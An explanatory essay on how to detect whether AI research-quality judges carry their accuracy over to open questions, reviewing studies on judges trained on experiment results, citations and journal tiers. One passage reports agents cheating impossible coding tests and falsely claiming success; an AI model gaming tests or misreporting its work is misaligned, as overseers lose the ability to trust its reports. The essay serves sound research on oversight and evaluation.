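# Warning signs that a research-quality judge fails on open questions

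## What a research-quality judge is, and why its errors on open questions are hard to see

A research-quality judge is a model or trained person that scores or ranks research ideas, arguments, or finished papers. Examples include a journal referee and a language model that picks the more promising of two project proposals. Models trained for that purpose already exist. How useful a judge's scores are depends on how often the judge is right. This is easy to find out for checkable questions, which are research questions whose answers somebody knows or can establish, because anyone can then mark the judgements right or wrong. It is impossible for now for open questions, which don't have answers yet.

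Developers want a research-quality judge mostly for open questions, but they can train and test it only on checkable ones, because its verdicts must be marked right or wrong. The difficulty is knowing whether the judge's accuracy transfers, meaning that it carries over from the questions the judge learned on to questions of another kind.

A judge might be trained on several thousand finished experiments on language models. For each one, it reads the plan and predicts the result, and the developers score its prediction against the recorded result. After training, it might be right nine times in ten on experiments it has never seen. A team then gives it the design of a new honesty test, a set of prompts meant to reveal whether a model asserts things it has reason to treat as false, and asks whether the test really measures honesty. The judge scores the test 8 out of 10. The team can't infer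 how reliable that score is from the judge's accuracy at predicting results, because there is no recorded answer to check the score against, and competent people disagree about what would settle the question.

When a judge gives an open question's answer a score of 8, a wrong score looks the same as a right one. That is why people look for warning signs, which are quantities they can measure without knowing the answers to the open questions and which should change when the judge's accuracy doesn't transfer to those questions.

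### Why anyone wants such a judge

AI systems now produce research faster than people can read and check it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, all from an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that an average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a day later OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others, because a sign error invalidated an argument in one that the other two reused. It also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his own field and found seven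 of them notable and only one formally verified. Another mathematician found even the list of abstracts, some 40 pages long, overwhelming.

Peer review is under the same strain, and machine judgement is entering it whether or not anybody has tested it. The machine-learning conference ICML involved over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers in 2026, and its organisers barred some of the reviewers from any use of language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5 percent of the barred reviewers who responded to an anonymous survey afterwards admitted to having used one.

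Some of that judgement is useful. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, published the results of AI checks on mathematical preprints in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). Among 656 papers from before August 2026, the search for counterexamples found that about 6 percent had a central claim that needed reworking. But counterexamples are a favourable case for a machine reviewer, because a human can verify one directly, without trusting the reviewer that found it. A score of 8 for an honesty test gives a human nothing to verify in this way.

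### The Security Institute's argument

The fullest account of this problem is *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. It examines a plan that several laboratories favour, which is to let AI agents take over more and more of alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The agents' work would include assessing whether the next generation of agents is safe. The paper sets aside the possibility of sabotage and argues that well-meaning agents could still produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment.

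The argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria.

Fuzziness does no harm by itself. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a photograph contain a bus, yet people label such photographs very well, and a model can learn from their labels. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement on them is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues call these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Random errors by reviewers tend to cancel over many labels, but if reviewers all err in the same direction, a model trained on their labels learns that bias.

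The paper's evidence that research contains such tasks comes from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that physics did find its mistake, and that repeated testing corrects bad judgement where hypotheses are easy to test. Testing does this less well in psychology, and they argue that nobody can count on it in alignment, because an over-optimistic assessment may lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. The historical examples show that whole fields can be wrong for decades, but the paper doesn't estimate how often this happens.

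If developers reward a model for research that human reviewers approve of, the model gets better at winning approval, and the errors that remain are disproportionately ones that reviewers miss. A judge trained on reviewers' verdicts would learn to miss the same errors. The paper's current evidence is about agents that do research, not judges that score it. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. People can catch most such failures today, and the claim that they will become harder to catch is a forecast.

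Direct training on human approval therefore won't work, at least for these tasks. One alternative is scalable oversight, which breaks the task into pieces that people can check. The other is to train on an easier task and hope that what the model learns carries over. Bowkis and colleagues call the easier task the training proxy and the intended one the true task. In their example, which is close to the one above, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the outcomes of existing honesty evaluations.

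For this to work, three claims must all hold. They are easiest to see with the honesty judge.

1. *The proxy and the true task are tightly coupled.* A judge that predicts experimental results well must, for that reason, also be good at telling whether a test measures honesty. Suppose that existing honesty tests ask factual questions and count the false answers. A model that is merely ignorant then scores as dishonest, while one that shades the truth only where nobody can look it up scores as honest. A judge could learn to predict those scores perfectly and pick up the confusion along with them.
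2. *The coupling survives the move from training to use.* Perhaps prediction and validity did go together for older models, which behaved alike inside and outside a test. If newer models can recognise a test, the old scores may say little about honesty elsewhere, and skill at predicting them no longer goes with skill at judging validity.
3. *The performance itself survives the move.* The judge may simply get worse when it reads unfamiliar designs about unfamiliar systems, even at predicting results.

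Bowkis and colleagues group the second and third claims as matters of robustness and worry about them less than the first, since developers can keep training a system on fresh data after they deploy it. This reassurance seems to me to hold only partly for a judge of open questions. New experiments keep finishing, so there will always be new marks for the proxy, and training on these can repair a failure of the third claim. But the experiments supply no marks for the true task, so if the coupling between the proxy and the true task has broken, more training improves the judge only on the proxy.

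The team also can't directly measure how well the judge does on the true task. It could ask experts to mark the judge's verdicts, but expert judgement on open questions is itself in doubt, and a team with reliable experts would have less need of the judge. Waiting for the field to settle a question can take decades, as it did for physicists with the aether. Deploying the model that passed the honesty test to see whether it deceives anyone risks the deception the test was supposed to prevent. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. One is a theory of generalisation good enough to predict transfer to the true task. The other is a better way to evaluate the true task, with finished research that the model has not yet seen as one possible stand-in.

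### What the easy-to-hard experiments found

Researchers had already studied a neighbouring problem in 2024, with difficulty in the place of openness. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, fitted language models to easy questions and tested them on hard ones, in four collections that ran from third-grade science to college-level subjects. They sorted the questions by seven measures of difficulty, among them school grade, expert rating and the number of reasoning steps. Their yardstick was the Supervision Gap Recovered:

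SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

Each term is accuracy on the hard test questions after training on easy data, on hard data, or not at all. If an untrained model gets 50 percent, one trained on hard data 60 and one trained on easy data 58, the SGR is 80 percent. The measured values were usually between 70 and 100 percent. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, however hard the question is. They also noticed that performance may start to decline once the gap between training and test questions is large enough.

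Those models answered questions themselves, whereas *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained models to evaluate answers, which is closer to what a research judge does. The evaluators were trained only on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels, and then scored candidate solutions to problems at all levels. Weighting each candidate answer by its evaluator score beat a simple majority vote, and by a wider margin on the harder problems. With 1,024 candidates per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5 percent accuracy on the 500-problem test.

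Sun and colleagues also used an evaluator as the reward in further training of a smaller model, which reached 34.0 percent overall. The previous best model, which was trained on all five levels, reached 33.0. The overall figure slightly overstates the transfer to harder problems, because most of the improvement over the starting model came on levels 1 to 3, where accuracy rose from 44.1 to 53.8 percent. On levels 4 and 5 it rose only from 14.9 to 16.0. The pattern was similar in programming. When an evaluator trained on introductory problems chose among sixteen attempts, the larger model solved 10.7 percent of interview-level problems instead of 6, and 3 percent of competition problems instead of 1. Evaluators do help on harder problems, but how much depends on what they are used for.

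*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) later found that transfer between difficulty levels was limited and shrank as the gap between training and test questions grew, whether training used the easier or the harder questions. It sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten difficulty bins using Item Response Theory, a statistical method that infers a question's difficulty from who answers it correctly. The result gives more weight to the caveat about large gaps than the 2024 headline did.

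*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) gives contrary evidence for one training method, on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's assessment of them. Students trained on grade-school word problems and students trained on very hard mathematics scored within two points of each other on average, though both generally trailed students trained on a broad mixture. These students had a capable teacher throughout, which nobody has for an open question. Neither of the two later studies tested judges.

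### Hard questions and open ones

In every one of these experiments, the researchers had the answers. The SGR cannot be calculated without them, because every term is an accuracy on hard test questions, and one term also requires a model trained on labelled hard data. Sun and colleagues compare their unlabelled hard problems to the Millennium Prize Problems. The comparison fits the training set-up but not the end of the experiment, when the researchers used the known answers to confirm that their evaluators worked.

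Research-level mathematics falls somewhere in between. A proof is either valid or not, but OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), an account of the company's attempts at ten research-level problems, acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Formal checking helps. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, and about 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's October release had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

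A case from November 2026 shows the limit of such checks. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released only Lean code, because the machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that the mathematician James Maynard told The New York Times he was "98 or 99 percent certain" of it, but the proof had not yet been confirmed. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim written at the top of the file, but not that this claim is the Riemann Hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains.

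The honesty test has the same weakness, because it may measure something other than honesty even if its code runs without errors and its statistics are sound. A number theorist can compare the theorem in the file with the standard statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but there is no agreed definition of honesty to compare the test with.

In a 2025 essay on whether AI can safely automate alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work by whether a number goes up. In normal science, experiments and formal methods constrain how people interpret the results. In what he calls conceptual research, people think and argue their way to a view without ever seeing the answer. He thinks humans have a weak record in conceptual research, and his examples include philosophy and futurism. Deciding whether the honesty test captures honesty is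 at least partly conceptual, even though running the test is normal science.

Carlsmith is nonetheless more hopeful than the Security Institute researchers. He thinks much of alignment research is normal science, which people evaluate fairly well, and that automating this part first would give researchers far more labour for testing judges on the rest. Their disagreement is largely about how much of the important work is open in the strict sense, and how much only seems open until someone designs the right experiment.

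### How a warning sign works

When nobody can check a judge's verdict, people can still examine how the judge reached it. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process behind it. A warning sign is evidence about the process. For instance, the team with the honesty test might rewrite its proposal in a more confident tone, leave the design unchanged and submit it again. If the score rises from 8 to 9, the team has evidence that tone affects the judge's scores, even without knowing whether the test measures honesty.

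The team wants to know how accurate the judge is on open questions, and it measures the change in score as a proxy. Some research supports four such proxies: the judge rewards persuasive writing over correct reasoning; it relies on length, prestige or familiar framings; independently trained judges increasingly disagree; and stated confidence matches actual accuracy less and less on questions that take months or years to resolve.

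Any of these signs can be a false alarm. Two judges may disagree because the evidence is balanced, and a clearer proposal may deserve a higher score if the first version left out something the reader needed. A judge can also fail without showing a given sign. For example, a judge might ignore tone completely but have learned from experiments that all confused ignorance with dishonesty. It would give the rewritten proposal the same score of 8, and other judges trained on those experiments would agree with it, but they would all be wrong.

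A warning sign's usefulness depends on its error rates. Suppose, for illustration, that transfer has failed for 10 judges in 100, and that the sign appears for 80 percent of the failed judges and 20 percent of the sound ones. It then flags 8 failed judges and 18 sound ones, so fewer than a third of the flagged judges have actually failed. Of the 74 judges it doesn't flag, 2 have failed. Such a sign is a good reason to examine a judge more closely, but not enough to justify discarding it.

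A team can estimate the 80 and the 20 only on questions with known answers, by counting how often the sign moved when the judge turned out to be wrong. Those rates may not hold on open questions, just as the judge's accuracy may not. There is some hope that they will, because a sign may depend on less than a judgement does. A change of tone, for example, can be recognised on any question. But a sign that tracked errors well on finished experiments could stop tracking them on the honesty test, and the team would see nothing unusual.

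## How such judges are trained, and how far their accuracy has carried over

Training a research-quality judge requires thousands of pieces of research that have already been rated in some way. Nobody rates research on that scale just to train a model, so developers use existing records of experimental results, citations or the standing of the journal that published the work. The choice determines what the judge learns to predict. It learns which method will work better if it is trained on results, which paper other researchers will cite if it is trained on citations, and where a study is likely to appear if it is trained on journals.

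### Experimental outcomes

Among the records used to train judges, experimental results come closest to a plain right answer. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to predict which of two AI research ideas works better. The judge reads a research goal (such as getting a model to ignore its safety training), the benchmarks, or standard tests, that measure success, and a summary of each idea that leaves out all results. The label is whichever idea won on more of the benchmarks. Both ideas come from the same paper, because a comparison between papers can reflect differences in set-up rather than in the ideas.

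Wen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 of these pairs, training it further to name the recorded winner. They also gave it a search tool that finds and summarises related papers. The test used 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea had appeared after the model's knowledge ended in June 2024. GPT-4.1 was right on 51.9 percent of these pairs with the search tool alone, and on 77.0 percent with both the tool and fine-tuning.

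For these figures, the judge sees each pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and gets credit only if it picks the winner both times. Random guessing therefore scores 25 percent if the judge guesses separately each time, and 50 percent if it sticks with the same idea in both orders.

Wen and colleagues tested the judge on 35 unpublished ideas from an earlier study, about half written by a language model and half by human experts. Researchers had already implemented all 35, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the existing method it was meant to improve on, which left 33 pairs after they dropped ties. The judge was right on 21 of them, or 63.6 percent.

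The measured drop is more than 13 points, but 33 pairs are too few to show whether the judge's underlying accuracy fell at all. The 95 percent confidence interval, which is the range of underlying accuracies that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 47 to 78 percent. That range includes both 50 percent, which is chance, and 77 percent, which would mean no drop. With the same success rate on a hundred pairs, the interval would be about 54 to 72 percent and would exclude both, but at 103 hours per idea, a hundred pairs would take more than 10,000 hours.

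Even a real fall in accuracy would be hard to interpret. The unpublished ideas were all about ways of prompting language models, whereas the published pairs also covered computer vision and robotics. On 45 published pairs about language models, which Wen and colleagues describe as a challenging subset, the judge scored 64.4 percent, almost the same as on the unpublished ideas. Majority votes among five specialists scored 48.9 percent on those pairs. The topic may therefore have mattered more than whether the ideas were published. Pairing new ideas with existing methods is another complication, because if two-thirds of the new ideas failed to improve on the old method, a judge could score 67 percent by always picking the old method.

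Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) ran a larger test of this kind of judge in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They took their labels from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a benchmark. The judge reads a research goal and two idea summaries, then predicts which idea scored higher on that benchmark. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on training data drawn from 10,619 pairs. It scored 77.1 percent on 869 test pairs under the same order-swapping rule, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without special training. The test ideas were new to the judge, but they came from the same pool of language-processing leaderboards as the training ideas.

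On 705 pairs from leaderboards in other areas, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties, the same judge scored 45.7 percent. GPT-5 scored 46.0 percent, so the trained judge had lost its entire advantage. The change of area may not be the only cause, because these pairs also came from later papers, a different model wrote the summaries, and Mule and colleagues no longer selected pairs by how far apart the scores were.

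Mule and colleagues also tested their judge on Wen and colleagues' test set, where it scored 63.4 percent. A version trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for correct ones, scored 67.5 percent. Mule and colleagues present this as successful transfer because untrained GPT-4.1 had scored only 51.4 percent. But the judge that Wen and colleagues trained for that test had scored 77.0 percent. The 8-billion-parameter judge was smaller and had no search tool, so the gap of about ten points isn't purely due to transfer, but the transfer looks less successful in this comparison than in the one with an untrained model.

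The 67.5 percent judge was supposed to explain its choices, but its explanations got worse during training, even though it transferred better. They often shrank to superficial claims, for instance that one idea was better because it was "more recent", when neither summary had a date.

### Citations

Almost every paper has a citation count, whereas experimental results exist only where somebody ran comparable experiments. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, could therefore build a training set of 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. Their model, Scientific Judge, reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers from the same field and period, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

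Tong and colleagues want the label to stand for a paper's potential impact, which they define as

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

where cₜ(p) is the number of new citations that paper p receives in year t after publication, and E is the expected value. The sum runs over all future years. The actual labels can count only the citations that have arrived so far, so for recent papers they measure early attention. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers start slowly.

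The largest Qwen3-based judge, with 30 billion parameters, scored 82.7 percent on 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7 percent before training. It did about as well on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the period its training data covered, scoring 83.1 percent.

Transfer between fields was weaker. Tong and colleagues trained a separate version on computer science papers alone, and it scored 70.9 percent in physics, against 81.2 for the version trained on all fields. The model had scored 64.4 in physics before any training. Hase and colleagues' formula for the Supervision Gap Recovered works here too, with computer science in place of the easy questions:

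(70.9 − 64.4) / (81.2 − 64.4) = 39 percent

Training on computer science improved the judge's performance in physics about 40 percent as much as training on all fields did. In the easy-to-hard experiments, the equivalent figure was usually between 70 and 100 percent.

Judges built on other base models behaved differently. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of them.

| Base model | Physics, untrained | Physics, trained on computer science | Physics, trained on all fields | All fields, main test | All fields, 2025 papers |
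|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 51.8 | 60.6 | 74.1 | 77.3 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 64.4 | 70.9 | 81.2 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 56.2 | 76.5 | 77.1 | 79.9 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 60.3 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 81.5 | 73.9 |

*The last two columns are for judges trained on all fields.*

The two judges built on Qwen2.5, an older series, lost almost nothing when they moved from computer science to physics, but they lost more than seven points on the 2025 papers. The Qwen3 judges showed the opposite pattern, losing more on physics than on the 2025 papers. One possible reason is that the Qwen3 models, which date from July 2025, had already been trained on text about that year's topics. Tong and colleagues report that training the judges still helped on papers published after each base model's release. The larger Qwen2.5 judge, for example, gained 14.6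 points on the 2025 papers but still scored 7.6 points lower there than on the main test.

### Journal tiers

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object to using citations as a label. Citations build up over years, they depend on the journal's prestige and on who knows the authors, and reviewers can't see them when deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. Gong and colleagues used editors' decisions instead. Experts in eight social sciences sorted journals into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited), and each article took its journal's tier.

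The judge's input is a pitch of 120 to 150 words that a language model wrote from the article. The pitch gives the research question and its theoretical framing but not the results, the authors or the journal. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned separate judges for each field, on roughly 2,100 to 5,600 pitches, to answer with the name of a tier. They tested the judges on 200 pitches per field (120 in management) from articles published after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

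The best judge in psychology was right on 85.5 percent of the pitches. The best in economics scored 69.5 percent, in management 59.2, in business and finance 55.5, and in public administration 55.0. Communication, sociology and political science fell between the extremes. Gong and colleagues have not measured the cause of this spread, but they suspect it arises because some fields have more standardised publishing practices.

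Gong and colleagues also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to sort the management pitches. The experts' majority vote was right on 41.6 percent of the pitches where it produced a winner. Eleven leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1 percent. Gong and colleagues take the poor scores of models not trained for the task as evidence that the trained judges rely on more than surface cues, since general-purpose models should already have picked up such cues.

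Their own results weaken that argument. When they showed models two management pitches and asked which ranked higher, GPT-4.1 was right 76.0 percent of the time without fine-tuning and 84.3 percent with it. Even without fine-tuning, then, it could evidently tell better-placed work from worse in most cases. It did badly on the four-tier test partly because that test also depends on where the model draws the line between tiers, so some of what the judges learned in training was how to use the scale. Six of the eleven general-purpose models never used the lowest tier.

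The scale also changes with time. A judge trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 percent on the management test, against 58.3 percent for the same model trained on recent articles. The judge trained on older articles rated about 50 percent too many pitches exceptional. Gong and colleagues conclude that what it had learned still applied but standards had risen, which fits its overly generous ratings. But the older training set was also smaller, with 3,368 pitches against 4,479, which may explain part of the difference.

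Shortening the pitches to between 40 and 60 words lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 55.0 to 49.2 percent, and that of a smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, from 57.5 to 33.3 percent. Both versions described the same research, although the shorter pitches gave the judges less information.

The hardest test of transfer applied four judges trained on management to the other seven fields, with no further training. Average accuracy ranged from 37.9 percent for GPT-4.1 down to 32.4 percent for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B. GPT-4.1 kept 43 percent of its advantage over the 25 percent expected from guessing, and Qwen3-4B kept 22 percent. Judges trained in those fields averaged between 58 and 65 percent. Outside management, the management judges were hardly better than Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged 34.3 percent over all eight fields without any fine-tuning on pitches labelled by tier.

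Gong and colleagues call this test exploratory and don't base their main claim on it. They claim that their method works in all eight fields if developers train a new judge for each one. For an open question, though, developers need a judge that works where no training labels exist.

### Accuracy at home is a poor guide

In these studies, a developer who picked the judge with the highest score on held-out questions would often have picked one that did worse than others in new fields or on other tests. Among the management judges, Qwen3-4B was the most accurate in their own field and the least accurate in other fields, and the reverse was true of GPT-4.1. The direct version of Mule and colleagues' judge scored about six points higher than the reinforcement-learning version on their own test, but four points lower on Wen and colleagues' test. The two largest citation judges trained only on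 computer science scored 82.7 and 83.5 percent in that field, but differed by eight points in physics.

The management judges' scores differed by only five pitches out of 120 in their own field, so their order there could easily be chance. The studies also compare only a few models, and in the management study the largest model transferred best, which suggests that size helps. Still, a developer could not have used the judges' scores in their own field to tell which one to trust in physics or sociology. Finding that out required marking answers in the new field, which can't be done for open questions.

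### Predicting reception and predicting correctness

Tong and colleagues argue that what their judge learned is general. They cite the philosopher David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and they treat citations as science's version of that verdict. They also report that training improved predictions for later papers and for fields outside the training data, and that the improvement remained when they compared papers with matching authors and institutions.

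Training on citations also improved predictions of other measures. On pairs of submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, the 30-billion-parameter judge picked the one with the higher review score 88.5 percent of the time, up from 76.8 before training. It picked the paper with the higher Altmetric score, a measure of online attention, 86.3 percent of the time, up from 78.1.

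Gong and colleagues make a related argument about journals. Individual reviewers agree with one another only a little more than they would by chance, yet thousands of their decisions over decades sort work into fairly consistent tiers. On this view, the decisions together reflect a judgement that no single reviewer could put into words but that a model can learn from examples.

Part of this case is convincing, because all the citation judges gained something in physics. A judge that had only memorised which topics were popular in computer science should have gained little there, since the two fields differ in vocabulary, methods and fashions. But the argument from many reviewers works only if their errors are independent. If reviewers share a preference, more of their decisions make it clearer to the model. Gong and colleagues themselves warn that a judge trained on journals may inherit a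 bias toward incremental work and dominant paradigms.

Accuracy that transfers between these labels doesn't show that a judge can recognize correct research, because citations, review scores, online attention and journal tiers all measure how other people responded to the research. Papers on the luminiferous aether would have done well on any of these measures for much of the nineteenth century.

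Suppose the better-received paper is also the better research in 80 pairs out of 100. A judge that predicts reception perfectly would score 100 percent on a citation test, although it would be wrong about quality in 20 pairs. If those 20 better-received papers were cited more because of a fashionable topic or a bold claim, the same things probably impressed reviewers and online readers. The judge would then also do well at predicting review scores and online attention, so those tests would not reveal its errors about quality. A judge that recognised quality perfectly would look worse, scoring only 80 percent on the citation test. Tong and colleagues' results are consistent with either kind of judge, or a mixture of the two.

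Some evidence suggests that predicting reception and predicting results are separate skills. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model without special training, scored 81.6 percent on the citation test, close to the best trained judge. General-purpose models did no better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' pairs, and GPT-5 scored 61.1 percent on the leaderboard pairs. The comparison is rough because the models come from different generations and the tasks differ. The citation test uses abstracts, which usually state what the researchers found, whereas Wen and colleagues removed the results from their summaries. This difference matters because a team choosing between proposals has no findings to show a judge.

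A more direct approach would be to test a citation-trained judge on Wen and colleagues' pairs. Mule and colleagues have already shown that these pairs can serve as an outside test. A high score would mean that the judge had also learned something about which methods work from predicting citations, while a score near chance would suggest that it had mostly learned what researchers like.

Judges trained on experimental outcomes avoid much of this problem, because whether a method scored higher on a benchmark doesn't depend on how popular it became. But a correct label shows only which method scored higher, and the benchmark may measure the wrong thing, as in the honesty test example.

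### Newer tests and individual taste

Several studies from 2026 use labels closer to the judgements people want. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels 1,099 machine-learning proposals from ICLR submissions with reviewers' soundness scores. This separates whether a method can work from whether the paper is exciting, though the label is still a reviewer's opinion.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark of AI safety proposals, and the closest to the honesty-test example. Each label marks which proposal in a pair experienced safety researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark includes only labels in which they expressed strong confidence. Even so, the estimated agreement among humans was 77 percent. Fable 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, matched the human preference 60 percent of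 the time. With only 92 pairs, the 95 percent interval runs from about 50 to 69 percent, so the model may have been little better than chance.

Researchers may disagree because there is no single verdict for a judge to learn. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) explores this possibility. Its system scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, importance and depth. A general model combines the scores into a preference, and the system adjusts this model to each researcher individually. The general model was trained on evidence that emerged after the proposals, such as results and follow-up work, but the finished system uses only information available at the time of the proposal.

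Seven quantum-algorithm researchers each compared 15 pairs of proposals to train the system and 10 more to test it. Accuracy, weighted by the researchers' confidence, was 0.693 when the system adjusted to each researcher and 0.680 when it did not. The test had 70 comparisons, so the gain amounts to about one comparison and could easily be chance. Differences between researchers were clearer, as two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs, so a judge that gives everyone the same answer cannot agree with both.

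Fan and colleagues also replaced their general model with Scientific Judge, kept the individual adjustment, and got an accuracy of 0.644. Scientific Judge, which was trained on citations, gave no advantage as a starting point. But this result doesn't cleanly measure how well it transfers to quantum proposals, because the adjustment had already changed its predictions.

None of these tests contains a strictly open question. Even Wen and colleagues' unpublished ideas had answers, because researchers had spent thousands of hours implementing them. The tests by Fan and colleagues and by Baig and colleagues come closer, since they don't require anyone to know whether a proposal would succeed. But their answers are only researchers' stated preferences, which may be wrong.

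The way the researchers chose their items probably makes the judges look better too. Wen and colleagues dropped ties, Tong and colleagues kept pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations, and Baig and colleagues filtered out weakly held preferences. These are sensible ways to get reliable labels, but they remove close calls. Mule and colleagues' results suggest the size of the effect, since their judge scored about 85 percent on pairs with wide score gaps and 71 percent on those with the narrowest. A team with an open question can't tell beforehand whether the gap is wide or narrow.

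## Rewarding persuasive and confident writing over correct reasoning

A judge trained on results, citations or journal tiers may learn to use confident writing as a proxy for correctness, because the two often occur together on checkable questions. Researchers with a clear result can state it in one sentence, but when their numbers aren't quite consistent, they tend to hedge or avoid discussing the discrepancy.

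Suppose a developer trains a judge on 100 finished studies, of which 50 reached correct conclusions. The writing is confident in 40 of the correct studies and 10 of the wrong ones. A judge that goes only by tone would judge 80 studies correctly. A judge that can follow the reasoning in half of the studies, and goes by tone in the rest, would judge about 90 correctly. The developer can't tell from a score of 90 how much of the judge's accuracy comes from tone.

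On open questions, the same judge might be able to follow the reasoning in only one case in ten. Tone may also be a weaker sign of correctness. Researchers whose studies were wrong hedged because they had run into some sign of trouble, but on an open question, a researcher who is wrong may never run into one. If right and wrong work are equally likely to sound confident, then out of 100 cases the judge would get 10 right by following the reasoning and about 45 of the other 90 right by luck. It would still give some proposals an 8 and others a 4, and the scores would look as informative as before.

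### Two matched-pair tests

Measuring how much a judge relies on tone requires matched pairs, meaning two versions of the same research that differ in only one controlled way. Comparing confident papers with hesitant ones isn't enough, because the confident papers may also be better.

In a wording test, the experimenter rewrites a paper in a bolder tone without changing its method, data or argument, so the score should stay the same. In a planted-error test, the experimenter inserts a mistake that undermines the conclusion but keeps the original tone, and the score should fall. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for four versions of one paper.

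| | Plain wording | Bold wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Fatal error | 6.7 | 7.3 |

Bold wording adds 0.6 points and the fatal error subtracts 0.3. The judge therefore does penalise the error, and a team that ran only the planted-error test might be satisfied. But the flawed bold paper scores 7.3 and the sound plain one 7.0, so the judge would rank them the wrong way round. In general, if W is the gain from bold wording and E is the loss from the error,

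score(flawed, bold) − score(sound, plain) = W − E

and the ranking goes wrong whenever W is larger than E.

The formula assumes that the two effects add. But bold prose might also make the judge more likely to miss the error, and the flawed bold paper would then score higher than 7.3. It is therefore safer to score all four versions than to calculate the fourth score. A team needs both tests, because a judge that gave every paper a 7 would pass the wording test, and a judge that marked a paper down after any edit would pass the planted-error test.

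### What model reviewers did with damaged papers

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, ran tests of both kinds on 508 papers that ICLR accepted in 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to edit the papers and then to review them. One edit removed important details of the method, another added typing errors and disorganised text, and a third exaggerated the paper's novelty. GPT-4o gave each version an overall rating from 1 to 10 and scores from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution.

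Removing details of the method lowered the overall rating by 0.07 points on average. The soundness score did not change significantly, even though the edit had damaged the paper's soundness. Only the presentation score fell significantly, and in some reviews GPT-4o treated the missing details as a fault in the writing. Adding typing errors and disorganising the text lowered the overall rating by 0.04 points, as did exaggerating the paper's novelty. On this evidence, GPT-4o did not reward exaggerated novelty, but it penalised missing method details only slightly more than typing errors and disorganised text.

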